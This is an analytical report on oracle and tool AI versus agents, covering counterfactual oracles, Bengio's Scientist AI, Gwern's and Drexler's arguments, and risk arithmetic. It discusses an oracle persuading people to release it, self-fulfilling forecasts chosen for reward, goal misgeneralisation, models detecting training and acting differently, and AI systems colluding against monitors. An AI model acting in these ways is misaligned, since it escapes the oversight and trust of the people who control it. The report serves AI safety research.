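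In Karnofsky's account, agents and tools both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that would also score well. Karnofsky thought even a very intelligent tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it would not want anything. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary error.

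Yudkowsky replied the following month that Google Maps is a misleading example because its task is simple. Everyone knows what makes a good route, and a driver can see the whole route on a map. A plan to eliminate a disease has far more consequences than anyone could read, so the tool has to select the ones people would care about. This requires a good model of human values, which is also one of the hardest parts of building a safe agent. If the plan has 10,000 foreseeable side effects and the summary has room for ten, the tool might leave out the collapse of a fishery. The user may then approve the plan and cause the collapse without any deception by the tool.

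Bostrom later gave an example of a search finding something its designers never imagined. Researchers used an evolutionary program, which keeps the best of many random variations, to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The program arrived at a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The program had no goals in any ordinary sense and did no harm, but a much more powerful search might return a plan that is just as strange and that its users don't understand well enough to reject.

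Later events partly support both men. Chatbots became widespread before capable agents did, but companies then gave chatbots the means to act. People have also struggled to check what chatbots tell them, which may be one reason chat models did not clearly help the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system trained through rewards might acquire a motive that Karnofsky's tool would lack. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a deliberately pessimistic case in which the oracle seeks as much reward as possible, would get the most by escaping human control, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade or trick people into releasing it. Such an oracle would always give that answer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had concluded in 2012 that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be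 dangerous.

An oracle could also cause harm without deceiving anyone. Suppose developers reward an oracle for accuracy and ask it how likely a particular bank is to suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. The chance is 10 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast of 10 percent would not change it. A forecast of 99 percent would cause a panic and raise the chance to 99 percent, while a forecast of 1 percent would reassure depositors and lower it to 1 percent.

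The developers score each forecast with a common penalty, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0. Lower scores are better. All the figures are invented.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run once people have read it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099 |
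| 1% | 1% | 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099 |

The 99 percent forecast has about a ninth of the expected penalty of the 10 percent forecast, even though all three are accurate once published. A system could learn to give the 99 percent forecast without aiming to harm the bank, because near-certain events are easier to forecast. The reassuring forecast scores as well as the 99 percent one, so the reward does not favour saving the bank over ruining it.

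The system has this incentive only if developers reward it for forecasts that people have had a chance to act on. If they rewarded it only for forecasts that nobody read, starting a panic would not increase its reward.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke turn that idea into a design they call the counterfactual oracle. For each question, a random process decides whether to hide the answer from everyone. It hides perhaps one answer in a hundred. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how closely its answer matched. Otherwise the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

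Let *F* be the quantity people want to know, *o* the oracle's answer, and *I* a number that is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 when people read it. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving the true average of *F*. The squared penalty, with a minus sign in front, is one such rule. Its expected value is

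−(variance of *F*) − (average of *F* − *o*)².

When nobody reads the oracle's answer, the oracle cannot change the variance of *F*. It can only make the second term zero, by answering with the average value *F* takes in those cases.

With one answer in a hundred hidden, a forecast of 10 percent for the bank has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 0.09, or 0.0009. A forecast of 99 percent can no longer cause a panic when it is hidden, so it will usually be badly wrong, and its expected penalty is about 0.0088. The honest forecast's expected penalty is now about a tenth of that. The oracle also gains nothing by persuading a reader to release it, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever there is a reader. This assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic system that marks its answers.

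The main drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, a company's actual profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. If the network correctly predicted that a company would make 6 without any forecast, publishing the prediction raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. To be correct once published, the forecast would have had to be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The experiment demonstrated the loss of accuracy, but it did not test safety, because such a simple network could not have manipulated anyone.

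The prediction may be exactly what people need from a warning, since it describes what will happen if they do nothing. But they would miss one warning in a hundred, and they could not make up for it by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expected them to do that, it would predict a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer, which would remove the protection against self-fulfilling forecasts.

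Many questions are also unsuitable because an automatic system must be able to mark the answers. For example, the oracle's answer about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when that answer is hidden. Learning is also slow because only hidden answers are marked. If the oracle needs 10,000 marked answers and one in a hundred is hidden, people have to ask about a million questions. An answer about the world in twenty years can't be marked until then. The design allows long answers, and people can ask several questions at once.

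### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider harmless. People read its answer, and the operators base the reward on what happens next. If the question is which of *n* shares will perform best over the next week, one possible reward is

*R* = (*n* − *r*) ÷ (*n* − 1),

where *r* is the chosen share's rank. With five shares, choosing the best earns 1, choosing the third best earns 0.5 and choosing the worst earns 0.

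The short list removes the oracle's means of manipulating people, though not its motive, because no answer on the list would lead to the oracle's release. The reward must also depend only on the current question, or the oracle might build a harmful message from several answers that are each harmless.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling ones. Suppose it can answer the bank question only with "run" or "no run", and that "run" would cause the same panic as a forecast of 99 percent. If "no run" did not affect depositors, it would be right 90 percent of the time, while "run" would be right 99 percent of the time, so the oracle would choose "run". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The bank question fails this test because the best answer would be "no run" if the oracle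 kept silent but becomes "run" if it speaks.

Restricting the oracle to a few harmless answers also makes it much less useful. Five bits, or five yes-or-no choices, allow 32 answers, whereas a page of explanation would take thousands of bits. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits. The operators could get five bits from each of two oracles, but only if they could check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the second. Otherwise each oracle might supply half of a harmful message.

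In return, people can ask questions that no automatic system could grade, such as which of 32 research projects they should fund. They could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They could compare the two projects using only their own judgement. But they would have to pay for a second project and perhaps wait years for the results.

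Both designs assume that the oracle cares only about the reward its developers specified, but training may not produce such a system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves as intended during training and safety tests but has learned a different goal that leads it to behave differently in use. If a counterfactual oracle had learned to care about something outside the current question, a reward of zero would not stop it from manipulating its readers. Training on the hidden answers would discourage manipulation only if the oracle gave manipulative answers during training.

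### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called the Scientist AI, which they hope will never form goals. The 2025 version has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and weighs them against one another, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two theories about a new medicine start out equally plausible, and that the results of a trial are nine times as likely under the first as under the second. Their weights are then 90 and 10 percent. If the first implies a 1 percent chance of serious harm and the second a 40 percent chance, the system's answer is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 4.9 percent. A system that kept only the more probable theory would answer 1 percent. Keeping several theories makes the system less likely to be confidently wrong.

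The proposed system would mainly be used to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. It could also help design experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system doesn't need goals to do any of this, because a scientist can explain how people behave without imitating them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed design, which begins with the training data. The system learns from records that distinguish facts from claims, rather than from raw text. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Most other material is recorded as something somebody said, with the source and date. For example, a Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes evidence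 of what the society wrote in 2025, and the system still has to judge whether the claim is true.

A predictor then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the data. When the data includes a claim somebody made, the predictor has to treat the claim's truth as one possible reason they made it. Another component, the Explainer, generates further statements that might help, much as a proof sketch can make a theorem easier to judge. The predictor estimates how likely those statements are to be true and can use them to improve its answer.

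Before releasing the answer, ordinary program code uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a harm people specified in advance, compared with giving no answer. If the odds would rise by more than a set proportion, the code withholds the answer. A rise in risk from 0.01 to 0.02 percent therefore counts about as much as a rise from 1 to 2 percent.

The main reason to expect the predictor to have no goals is a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Developers must never reward, rank or select a version of the predictor because of the effects its answers have or might have on the world. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records. If its forecast caused a bank run, developers could include the run in the data for a later system, but the predictor that made the forecast would not be rewarded for it. Even choosing between two versions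 by their accuracy after release would break the rule.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this predictor can account for how people will react to its forecast. The surrounding code looks for forecasts that would still be accurate once published, and in the bank example 1, 10 and 99 percent all qualify. The code then selects which one to release, using explicit rules that people can inspect. If the rules favour the least harmful option, the system publishes 1 percent, which reassures the depositors. The system still influences what happens, but people have openly chosen the direction of that influence and can change it.

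### How strong is the mathematical argument?

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of a specified harm too far even with the release checks in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Untrained, randomly generated predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

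The proof is short if its conditions are granted. The hard part is showing that *R* and *C* are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor meant to block harmful replies from a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 people through 100 critical replies each, the predictor would have to make 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would make them all.

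This number is only an illustration. The theorem does not require the errors to be independent, but the number could be very different if they are not. If a single mistaken belief, such as that cutting people off from their families does them no harm, produced all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as one in a hundred. A neural network that uses the same internal features for many questions may well make errors related in this way.

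The argument for a small *C* is that training contains no signal that favours harmful predictors. This rules out one obvious way for training to produce them, but training could still favour a dangerous method of reasoning because it makes predictions more accurate. The formula does not show how likely that is.

Experiments could help, but LawZero has not yet published a test of a working Scientist AI. LawZero's research list includes one experiment from 2026, on ordinary language models. Researchers altered a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it to identify that sentence. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could all do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. With a few examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of alteration.

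One of these, called dropout, is a technique developers have used in training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about tests of other systems, because a model that detected training might behave differently during it. None of this is evidence for or against the Scientist AI.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The article describes the system as having no goals and no instinct to survive, but for now those are design aims.

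### Could goals arise anyway?

A strong predictor needs some ability to reason about goals. To forecast what a general or a chess champion will do, it may have to work out a good plan from that person's point of view. The worry is that training might produce a planner inside the predictor that uses the same ability to pursue its own goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting a plan differs from choosing answers to bring it about, and that their training never rewards choosing answers for that purpose. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out. And a predictor that repeatedly understated a danger would be less accurate, so training would penalise it. On these grounds, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. LawZero says this argument does not cover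 misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

The penalty for understating a danger might be very small. The design requires training to give some minimum weight to questions about safety, but doesn't specify how much. Suppose the weight is 1 percent, and a dangerous predictor has to answer only one in a hundred of those questions falsely. Its false answers would carry about 0.01 percent of the total weight, so it could still score well overall. The case for safety would then depend mainly on such predictors being rare, which nobody has established.

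Bengio and colleagues illustrate a stricter form of consequence invariance with an object that moves left or right along a line. Any forecast that gives the object a 25 to 75 percent chance of moving right makes itself true, so a predictor could use its forecasts to steer the object towards a chosen point on the right. The stricter rule prevents this by requiring the predictor to treat mirror-image situations alike, so any pull towards a point on the right must be matched by an equal pull towards the corresponding point on the left. But the predictor could still steer the object towards the centre, which is its own mirror image.

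Another objection is that a system trained on human text may imitate the people who wrote it, including their ambition, dishonesty and fear of death. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text that mentions bad behaviour can make an AI more likely to behave that way. LawZero expects that separating facts from claims will prevent this. The predictor would treat a text in which someone plots to avoid punishment as evidence about that person, and would have to explain the text rather than continue it. Bengio and colleagues also want to train the predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people.

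This is a promising answer, but Bengio and colleagues describe what the separation must achieve without giving a finished method. A subtler problem is that, outside science and mathematics, the data would contain few directly verified facts, so the predictor might learn to treat "this is true" as meaning "a well-informed person would say this". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the intended meaning because facts explain many different claims at once, but they present this as an assumption that experiments need to check. They suggest that adapting an existing language model to their method could provide early evidence, even though the final system should not start from one.

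Even if the method worked, people would have trouble confirming that the predictor had no goals. The Explainer would help by showing the statements behind an answer, and a false justification would have to be consistent with the probabilities the predictor gave elsewhere. But Bengio and colleagues accept that the system might still have hidden beliefs that it cannot put into words. They propose training many predictors from different random starting points and searching them for dangerous behaviour. This could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare if many were found, but it could not prove the claim even if none were.

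The number of training runs needed is also a problem. In the deployment model, Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics implied waiting until the AI risk fell to 0.34 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.34 percent of training runs produce a dangerous predictor, researchers would need about 880 runs in a row without one, since 0.9966<sup>880</sup> is about 0.05. They would also have to be sure of recognising any dangerous predictor that appeared. Nobody could afford so many runs at the scale of the most advanced systems. Smaller predictors would be cheaper to test, but researchers would need a reason to think the results applied to larger ones.

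## Would answers alone be enough to reduce the other risks?

Even if researchers overcame these difficulties and built an honest oracle with no goals of its own, it would not stop an outbreak unless somebody acted on its answers. How much it could reduce the danger from engineered pathogens, nuclear war or other people's AI therefore depends on what prevents people from protecting themselves now. Nobody knows what to do about some threats, but for many others people know what to do and have not paid for it, or cannot get governments to agree to it.

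### What holds protective measures back

The table groups protective measures by their main obstacle. The groupings are rough, because most measures face more than one.

| Measure | Main obstacle | What an oracle would speed up | What it would leave as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine design | Knowledge | The choice of promising candidates | Trials, factories and public trust |
| Methods for detecting unfamiliar pathogens | Knowledge | Ideas about what to measure | Tests on real samples |
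| Alignment theory | Knowledge | Proofs and proposals for experiments | Evidence that the theory fits real systems |
| Air filters and far-UVC lamps | Building and money | Cheaper designs | Installation in millions of rooms |
| Protective equipment | Building and money | Better masks and suits | Stockpiles |
| Networks that sequence samples from sewage and patients | Building and money | Interpretation of the data | Machines, staff and steady funding |
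| Rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA | Agreement and enforcement | Drafting, and better screening software | Laws, and checks that suppliers obey them |
| Arms control | Agreement and enforcement | Ideas for inspections | Willingness to admit inspectors |
| A halt to dangerous AI | Agreement and enforcement | Forecasts and methods of verification | Getting every developer to stop |

In the last pandemic, designing a vaccine took almost no time. The American company Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but the American regulator did not authorise the vaccine until 18 December. An oracle that produced the design instantly would have saved two days out of about 340. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19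 vaccine, and a better design would have done little to change that.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*]

times faster. With *p* at 2/340, even an infinitely fast design step makes the whole process only 0.6 percent faster.

But COVID-19 was a favourable case because scientists had spent years studying related viruses. Researchers still have no HIV vaccine after four decades, and an oracle might save far more than two days there. An engineered pathogen could resemble either case. An oracle could also help before an outbreak by suggesting designs for companies to test in advance, or by identifying candidates more likely to succeed in trials.

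Money is a larger obstacle for clean air. At an invented price of $500 a room, the $49 million that the three new biosecurity companies raised together would equip 98,000 rooms, about one in each American public school. If an oracle's answers halved the price, the same money would equip twice as many rooms, but somebody would still have to pay for them. Researchers also need to study how well far-UVC works in ordinary buildings and whether long exposure is safe.

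Many DNA suppliers already screen customers and orders voluntarily, so workable methods exist. Better software would help, but only governments can require the other suppliers to screen. The experts surveyed on AI and epidemics assumed such a legal requirement when they judged that safeguards could remove most of the added risk.

### Answers that a computer can check

An oracle is most useful where people can check its answers easily. Mathematics is the best example, and a recent release of AI-written proofs gives some idea of what to expect.

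On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced the release of new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot. Nearly every result came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. This is close to how people would use an oracle, because the system received a question and returned its answer as text.

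There was about one published group for every eleven problems. That success rate is not a serious drawback if people can easily identify the right answers. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The same model also produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17 hours, about a fifth as long.

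But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Lean proofs covered only about 42 percent of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalised results could have problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

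OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one manuscript, but the other two relied on the same construction. The company also revised 14 others. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the release, which is a minimum because reviewing the rest will take time.

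A computer can also verify the wrong thing. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the Lean code probably contained a correct solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. So the mismatch is probably harmless here, but it would matter much more if engineers relied on a verified safety proof for a control system and the proof turned out to be about a slightly different system.

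Some of the papers are also hard to understand. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Later in October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics. A committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced the proof is correct.

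People can sometimes benefit from a correct answer without understanding it. If a computer confirms that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, the program is safer to use even if no one can follow the proof. But a government deciding whether to evacuate a city or give a new vaccine to millions of people has no such checker, so it needs reasons that its officials can examine.

### Answers that need experiments

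Biology mostly depends on experiments. Suppose, with invented figures, that an oracle gives eleven answers and only one is right. If they are proofs and each takes 17 hours to formalise and check, one computer system can finish all eleven in about eight days. If they are medicines and each needs a year-long trial, testing them one after another could take eleven years. Testing them all at once would take a year but need eleven times as many volunteers and doctors.

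Bengio and colleagues think a non-agentic system could still speed up such research. Their proposed Scientist AI would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between its competing theories, and people would run them and add the results to its data.

Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose scientists want to know the temperature at which a vaccine spoils, to within a thousandth of the possible range. They would need about a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if each test halved the remaining range. That would save a lot of material and labour, but if each test takes a week, the ten tests would still take ten weeks, because each temperature depends on the previous result.

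Alignment theory has some of the advantages of mathematics and some of the difficulties of biology. For example, a computer could check the proof about the Scientist AI, but not whether the numbers in it are small enough for a real neural network. Experiments on AI systems are faster than clinical trials, though, so an oracle is more likely to help quickly with alignment research than with vaccines.

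### How much risk a partial solution justifies

The deployment model assumed that a safe superintelligence would end all the other risks, but an oracle would remove only some of them. Let *f* be the fraction of the background hazard *d* that it removes. The remaining hazard, (1 − *f*)*d*, continues after deployment. If people deploy the oracle after *t* years, their chance of surviving until some distant year *T* is

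e<sup>−*dt*</sup> × (1 − *r*) × e<sup>−(1 − *f*)*d*(*T* − *t*)</sup>.

The hazard that the oracle cannot remove is present both before and after deployment, so it has no effect on the best date. Only the removable part, *fd*, gives people a reason to hurry. It takes the place of *d* in the earlier rule, and the acceptable AI risk becomes

*r* = *fd* ÷ (*k* + *fd*).

This extension is not Bostrom's, and the figures are this report's own arithmetic. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. The acceptable risk is then about 1 percent for a system that ends every other danger, and 0.3 percent for an oracle that removes only 30 percent of the background hazard (*f* = 0.3). To be ready as soon as the more powerful system, the oracle must carry no more than about 30 percent of that system's risk.

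The next table compares such an oracle with an agent that has a 10 percent risk today and would end all the other dangers. The comparison assumes that safety work reduces the risk from each system at the same rate.

| Oracle's risk compared with the agent's | Oracle's risk today | Best wait before using the oracle (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 35 years |
| 30 percent of it | 3% | 23 years, the same as for the agent |
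| A tenth of it | 1% | 12 years |
| A hundredth of it | 0.1% | None |

Nobody knows the value of *f*. It might be fairly high if most of the danger came from diseases that lacked a treatment. It would be low if most of the danger came from rivalry between states, or if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right and safety depends on preventing anyone from misusing an easily available technology.

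The formula also leaves out one large benefit. People could use an oracle while they kept working on a safe agent, and its answers might speed up that work. In that case an oracle could be worth having even if it did nothing directly about pathogens.

### Harmful questions and unread plans

An honest oracle could make the other risks worse by answering the wrong person. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom writes that even an oracle that worked exactly as intended could give its operator "a decisive strategic advantage", which the operator might not use for the common good. The operator could use the answers to carry out a harmful plan even if the AI had no plan of its own.

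In the formula, *f* has to be the net reduction in the hazard. If an oracle removed 30 percent of the background hazard but misuse added 20 percent, *f* would be 0.1, and the acceptable AI risk would fall to about 0.1 percent. If misuse added more than the oracle removed, no AI risk would be worth accepting.

The usual reply is that developers can control who asks questions and which answers they receive, for instance with the Scientist AI's release check. Such a check could work well against members of the public. It offers much less protection against a government or company that owns the oracle, since the owner can change or remove the rules. Protection against the owner would have to come from people the owner doesn't control, such as inspectors who can see the questions and answers.

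Users may also follow good-looking answers without understanding them. Gwern points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check it. "Advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, shows how this can happen. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

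The chess example shows that human approval can become useless as a check on quality. It is less relevant to checking whether a plan's aim is acceptable, because chess players agree on what counts as winning. A health minister who can't improve on an oracle's vaccination schedule may still notice that it leaves out prisoners or requires soldiers to enter people's homes. This check fails only if the minister stops reading the plan or the plan is too long for anyone to read.

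The plan might also recommend giving the AI more power. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best way to achieve a goal has to consider all its owner's resources, and that one of the most effective is the AI itself. If officials ask for the fastest way to distribute a vaccine, an honest answer may be to let the AI control the warehouses and lorries. The oracle could give this answer without wanting power. Its users can rule out such plans in advance, but the vaccination campaign would then be slower.

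Questions about facts are safer than requests for plans. Bengio and colleagues warn that if people ask the Scientist AI for plans of action, some of the dangers of agents could return even though nobody rewards it for results. A search for plans that are very likely to succeed resembles a search for the highest reward. If a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, the search may find a loophole in them. Using an oracle only to estimate how well a lamp disinfects a room would avoid much of this danger, but people would have to do much more of the planning themselves.

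### Would people keep using an oracle?

Gwern expects agents to displace tools, partly because of the same kind of bottleneck that limits the value of faster vaccine design. By Amdahl's law, as other steps speed up, the slowest step takes up most of the total time. When people must approve every action, that step is usually human review. If review takes half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, so a company that removes the review can go much faster.

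Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to examine, how long to think about a problem and what to try next. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became stronger than any human only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never come up in human games. Gwern adds a short proof that agents cannot be worse than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do whatever a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting does not help.

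The economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. By 2026 the leading companies were selling agents that write and run software, and many customers no longer approved each step.

The mathematics release gives more mixed support to the prediction about intelligence. The Indian Express reports that the Navier–Stokes result required a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing, so the hardest problem needed more than a single response. But the swarm didn't need control of factories or bank accounts to do the mathematics. Most of the advantages Gwern describes come from choices the system makes about its own computation and training. An oracle could have many of these advantages and still affect the world only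 through its answers, as long as training it to make such choices did not give it goals.

Gwern's case is stronger where learning requires action in the world. In the vaccine example, an AI that ran its own laboratory could start the next test as soon as the last one finished, without waiting for a scientist to read its suggestion, book the equipment and report the result. People who use an oracle instead give up some speed to keep human control over the laboratory. The loss might be small for experiments that take weeks, because an hour of review adds less than 1 percent to a week-long test.

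Law can also keep people involved in decisions. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes may slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Regulators already decide whether companies may sell a medicine, and voters would probably object if an AI took over that decision. People may therefore keep using oracles for longer in public health than in finance or war, where delay gives rivals an advantage.

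None of this would prevent other people from building agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who can build an aligned general AI, whether or not its components are tools, could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent. A safe oracle would reduce the risk from other people's agents only if its answers helped people to stop those agents or make them safe.

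Oracles might make later agents more dangerous. *llms as a planning overhang* suggests that agents could advance faster once they arrive if they can use tools that are already good at planning and forecasting. One possible conclusion it considers is to speed up research on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that the first agents are fairly weak. That would make sense only if people learned from weak agents how to control stronger ones. Otherwise, the danger would come sooner and leave less time for alignment research.

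### Services in place of a single agent

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people don't have to choose between a weak oracle and a dangerous agent. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that they can organise very capable AI much as they organise companies and governments, with separate systems for separate jobs. In a vaccination campaign, several systems would compete to propose plans and criticise them, and officials would choose a plan with advice from other systems. Specialised agents would then carry out small parts of it, each with its own budget and deadline, while other systems monitored the work and reported to the officials.

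Drexler therefore accepts that somebody or something has to act, but denies that one AI needs to control the whole process. Under his proposal, specialised agents could manage factories and deliveries, so it would deal with more of the obstacles in the first table than an oracle could, though it could not make rival governments trust one another.

The systems might cooperate against their users. Drexler thinks people can prevent this by making successful collusion difficult. They can use many systems with different training and opposing tasks, restrict communication between them, and design the process so that a single honest critic can expose a deception. They can also give each system one question at a time, with no record of earlier ones, so that cooperation cannot develop through repeated interactions.

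The benefit depends on how independent the critics are. Suppose, for illustration, that each critic misses a dangerous flaw one time in five. Three independent critics would all miss it 0.8 percent of the time, and ten would almost never all miss it. But if 5 percent of flaws fall into a blind spot that all the critics share, adding more critics can't bring the combined failure rate below 5 percent. Shared blind spots are a realistic worry because only a few companies build the most capable models, and they train them on much of the same text.

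Drexler thinks diversity is practical and natural, since competing systems also give better answers. He is probably right that people can arrange it, but customers may still choose one convenient agent from one company. He also recognises that well-behaved AI would not be enough, because incompetent or malicious people could build something dangerous, so he wants AI to help create strong defences as well as good plans.

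Bengio and colleagues put more weight on research. They want to ask the Scientist AI whether a reliably safe superintelligent agent can be built and, if so, how. Researchers could ask an ordinary agent the same questions, but it might mislead them into building something that served the agent's own purposes. This is a good use for an oracle because the obstacle is mainly knowledge and the users are experts who can test many of the answers. If the answer is that no such agent is possible, somebody still has to persuade every developer to stop.

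A faster pace of safety research could be worth more than the oracle's direct help with pathogens. In the earlier example with a 0.1 percent background hazard, launching a powerful agent at the best time gave a 96.7 percent chance of success. If an oracle doubled the pace of safety work from now on, that chance would rise to 98.0 percent. Even if the oracle removed none of the background hazard, using it would be better than never having it as long as its own risk was below about 1.3 percent. Waiting until the oracle was safer might be better still. The result assumes that developers would use the research and hold back until the agent was safe enough, which competition might prevent.

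Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, at the research organisation Forethought, argued in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) for speeding up particular AI applications that help humanity handle existential risks, rather than waiting for a general oracle. Some, such as forecasting systems, would improve judgement. Others would help people coordinate, for example by supporting negotiations or checking that each side keeps an agreement. A third group would deal with specific dangers through automated alignment research or better biological defences.

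Two governments may refuse an arms treaty because each expects the other to cheat, or because inspections would reveal military secrets. An oracle seems unable to remove these obstacles, but a system that could confirm compliance without revealing anything else would remove one reason for refusing. It would not change the mind of a government that wanted to cheat, though that government would find it harder to use the lack of verification as an excuse.

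People also take time to adopt useful tools. Officials are unlikely to rely on a forecasting system for the first time in the opening week of an epidemic, even if its forecasts are excellent. They would have more reason to trust it if it had forecast several ordinary flu seasons and they had seen where it went wrong. Health agencies could start these trials with existing models, since the trials require neither superintelligence nor control over anything outside the computer.
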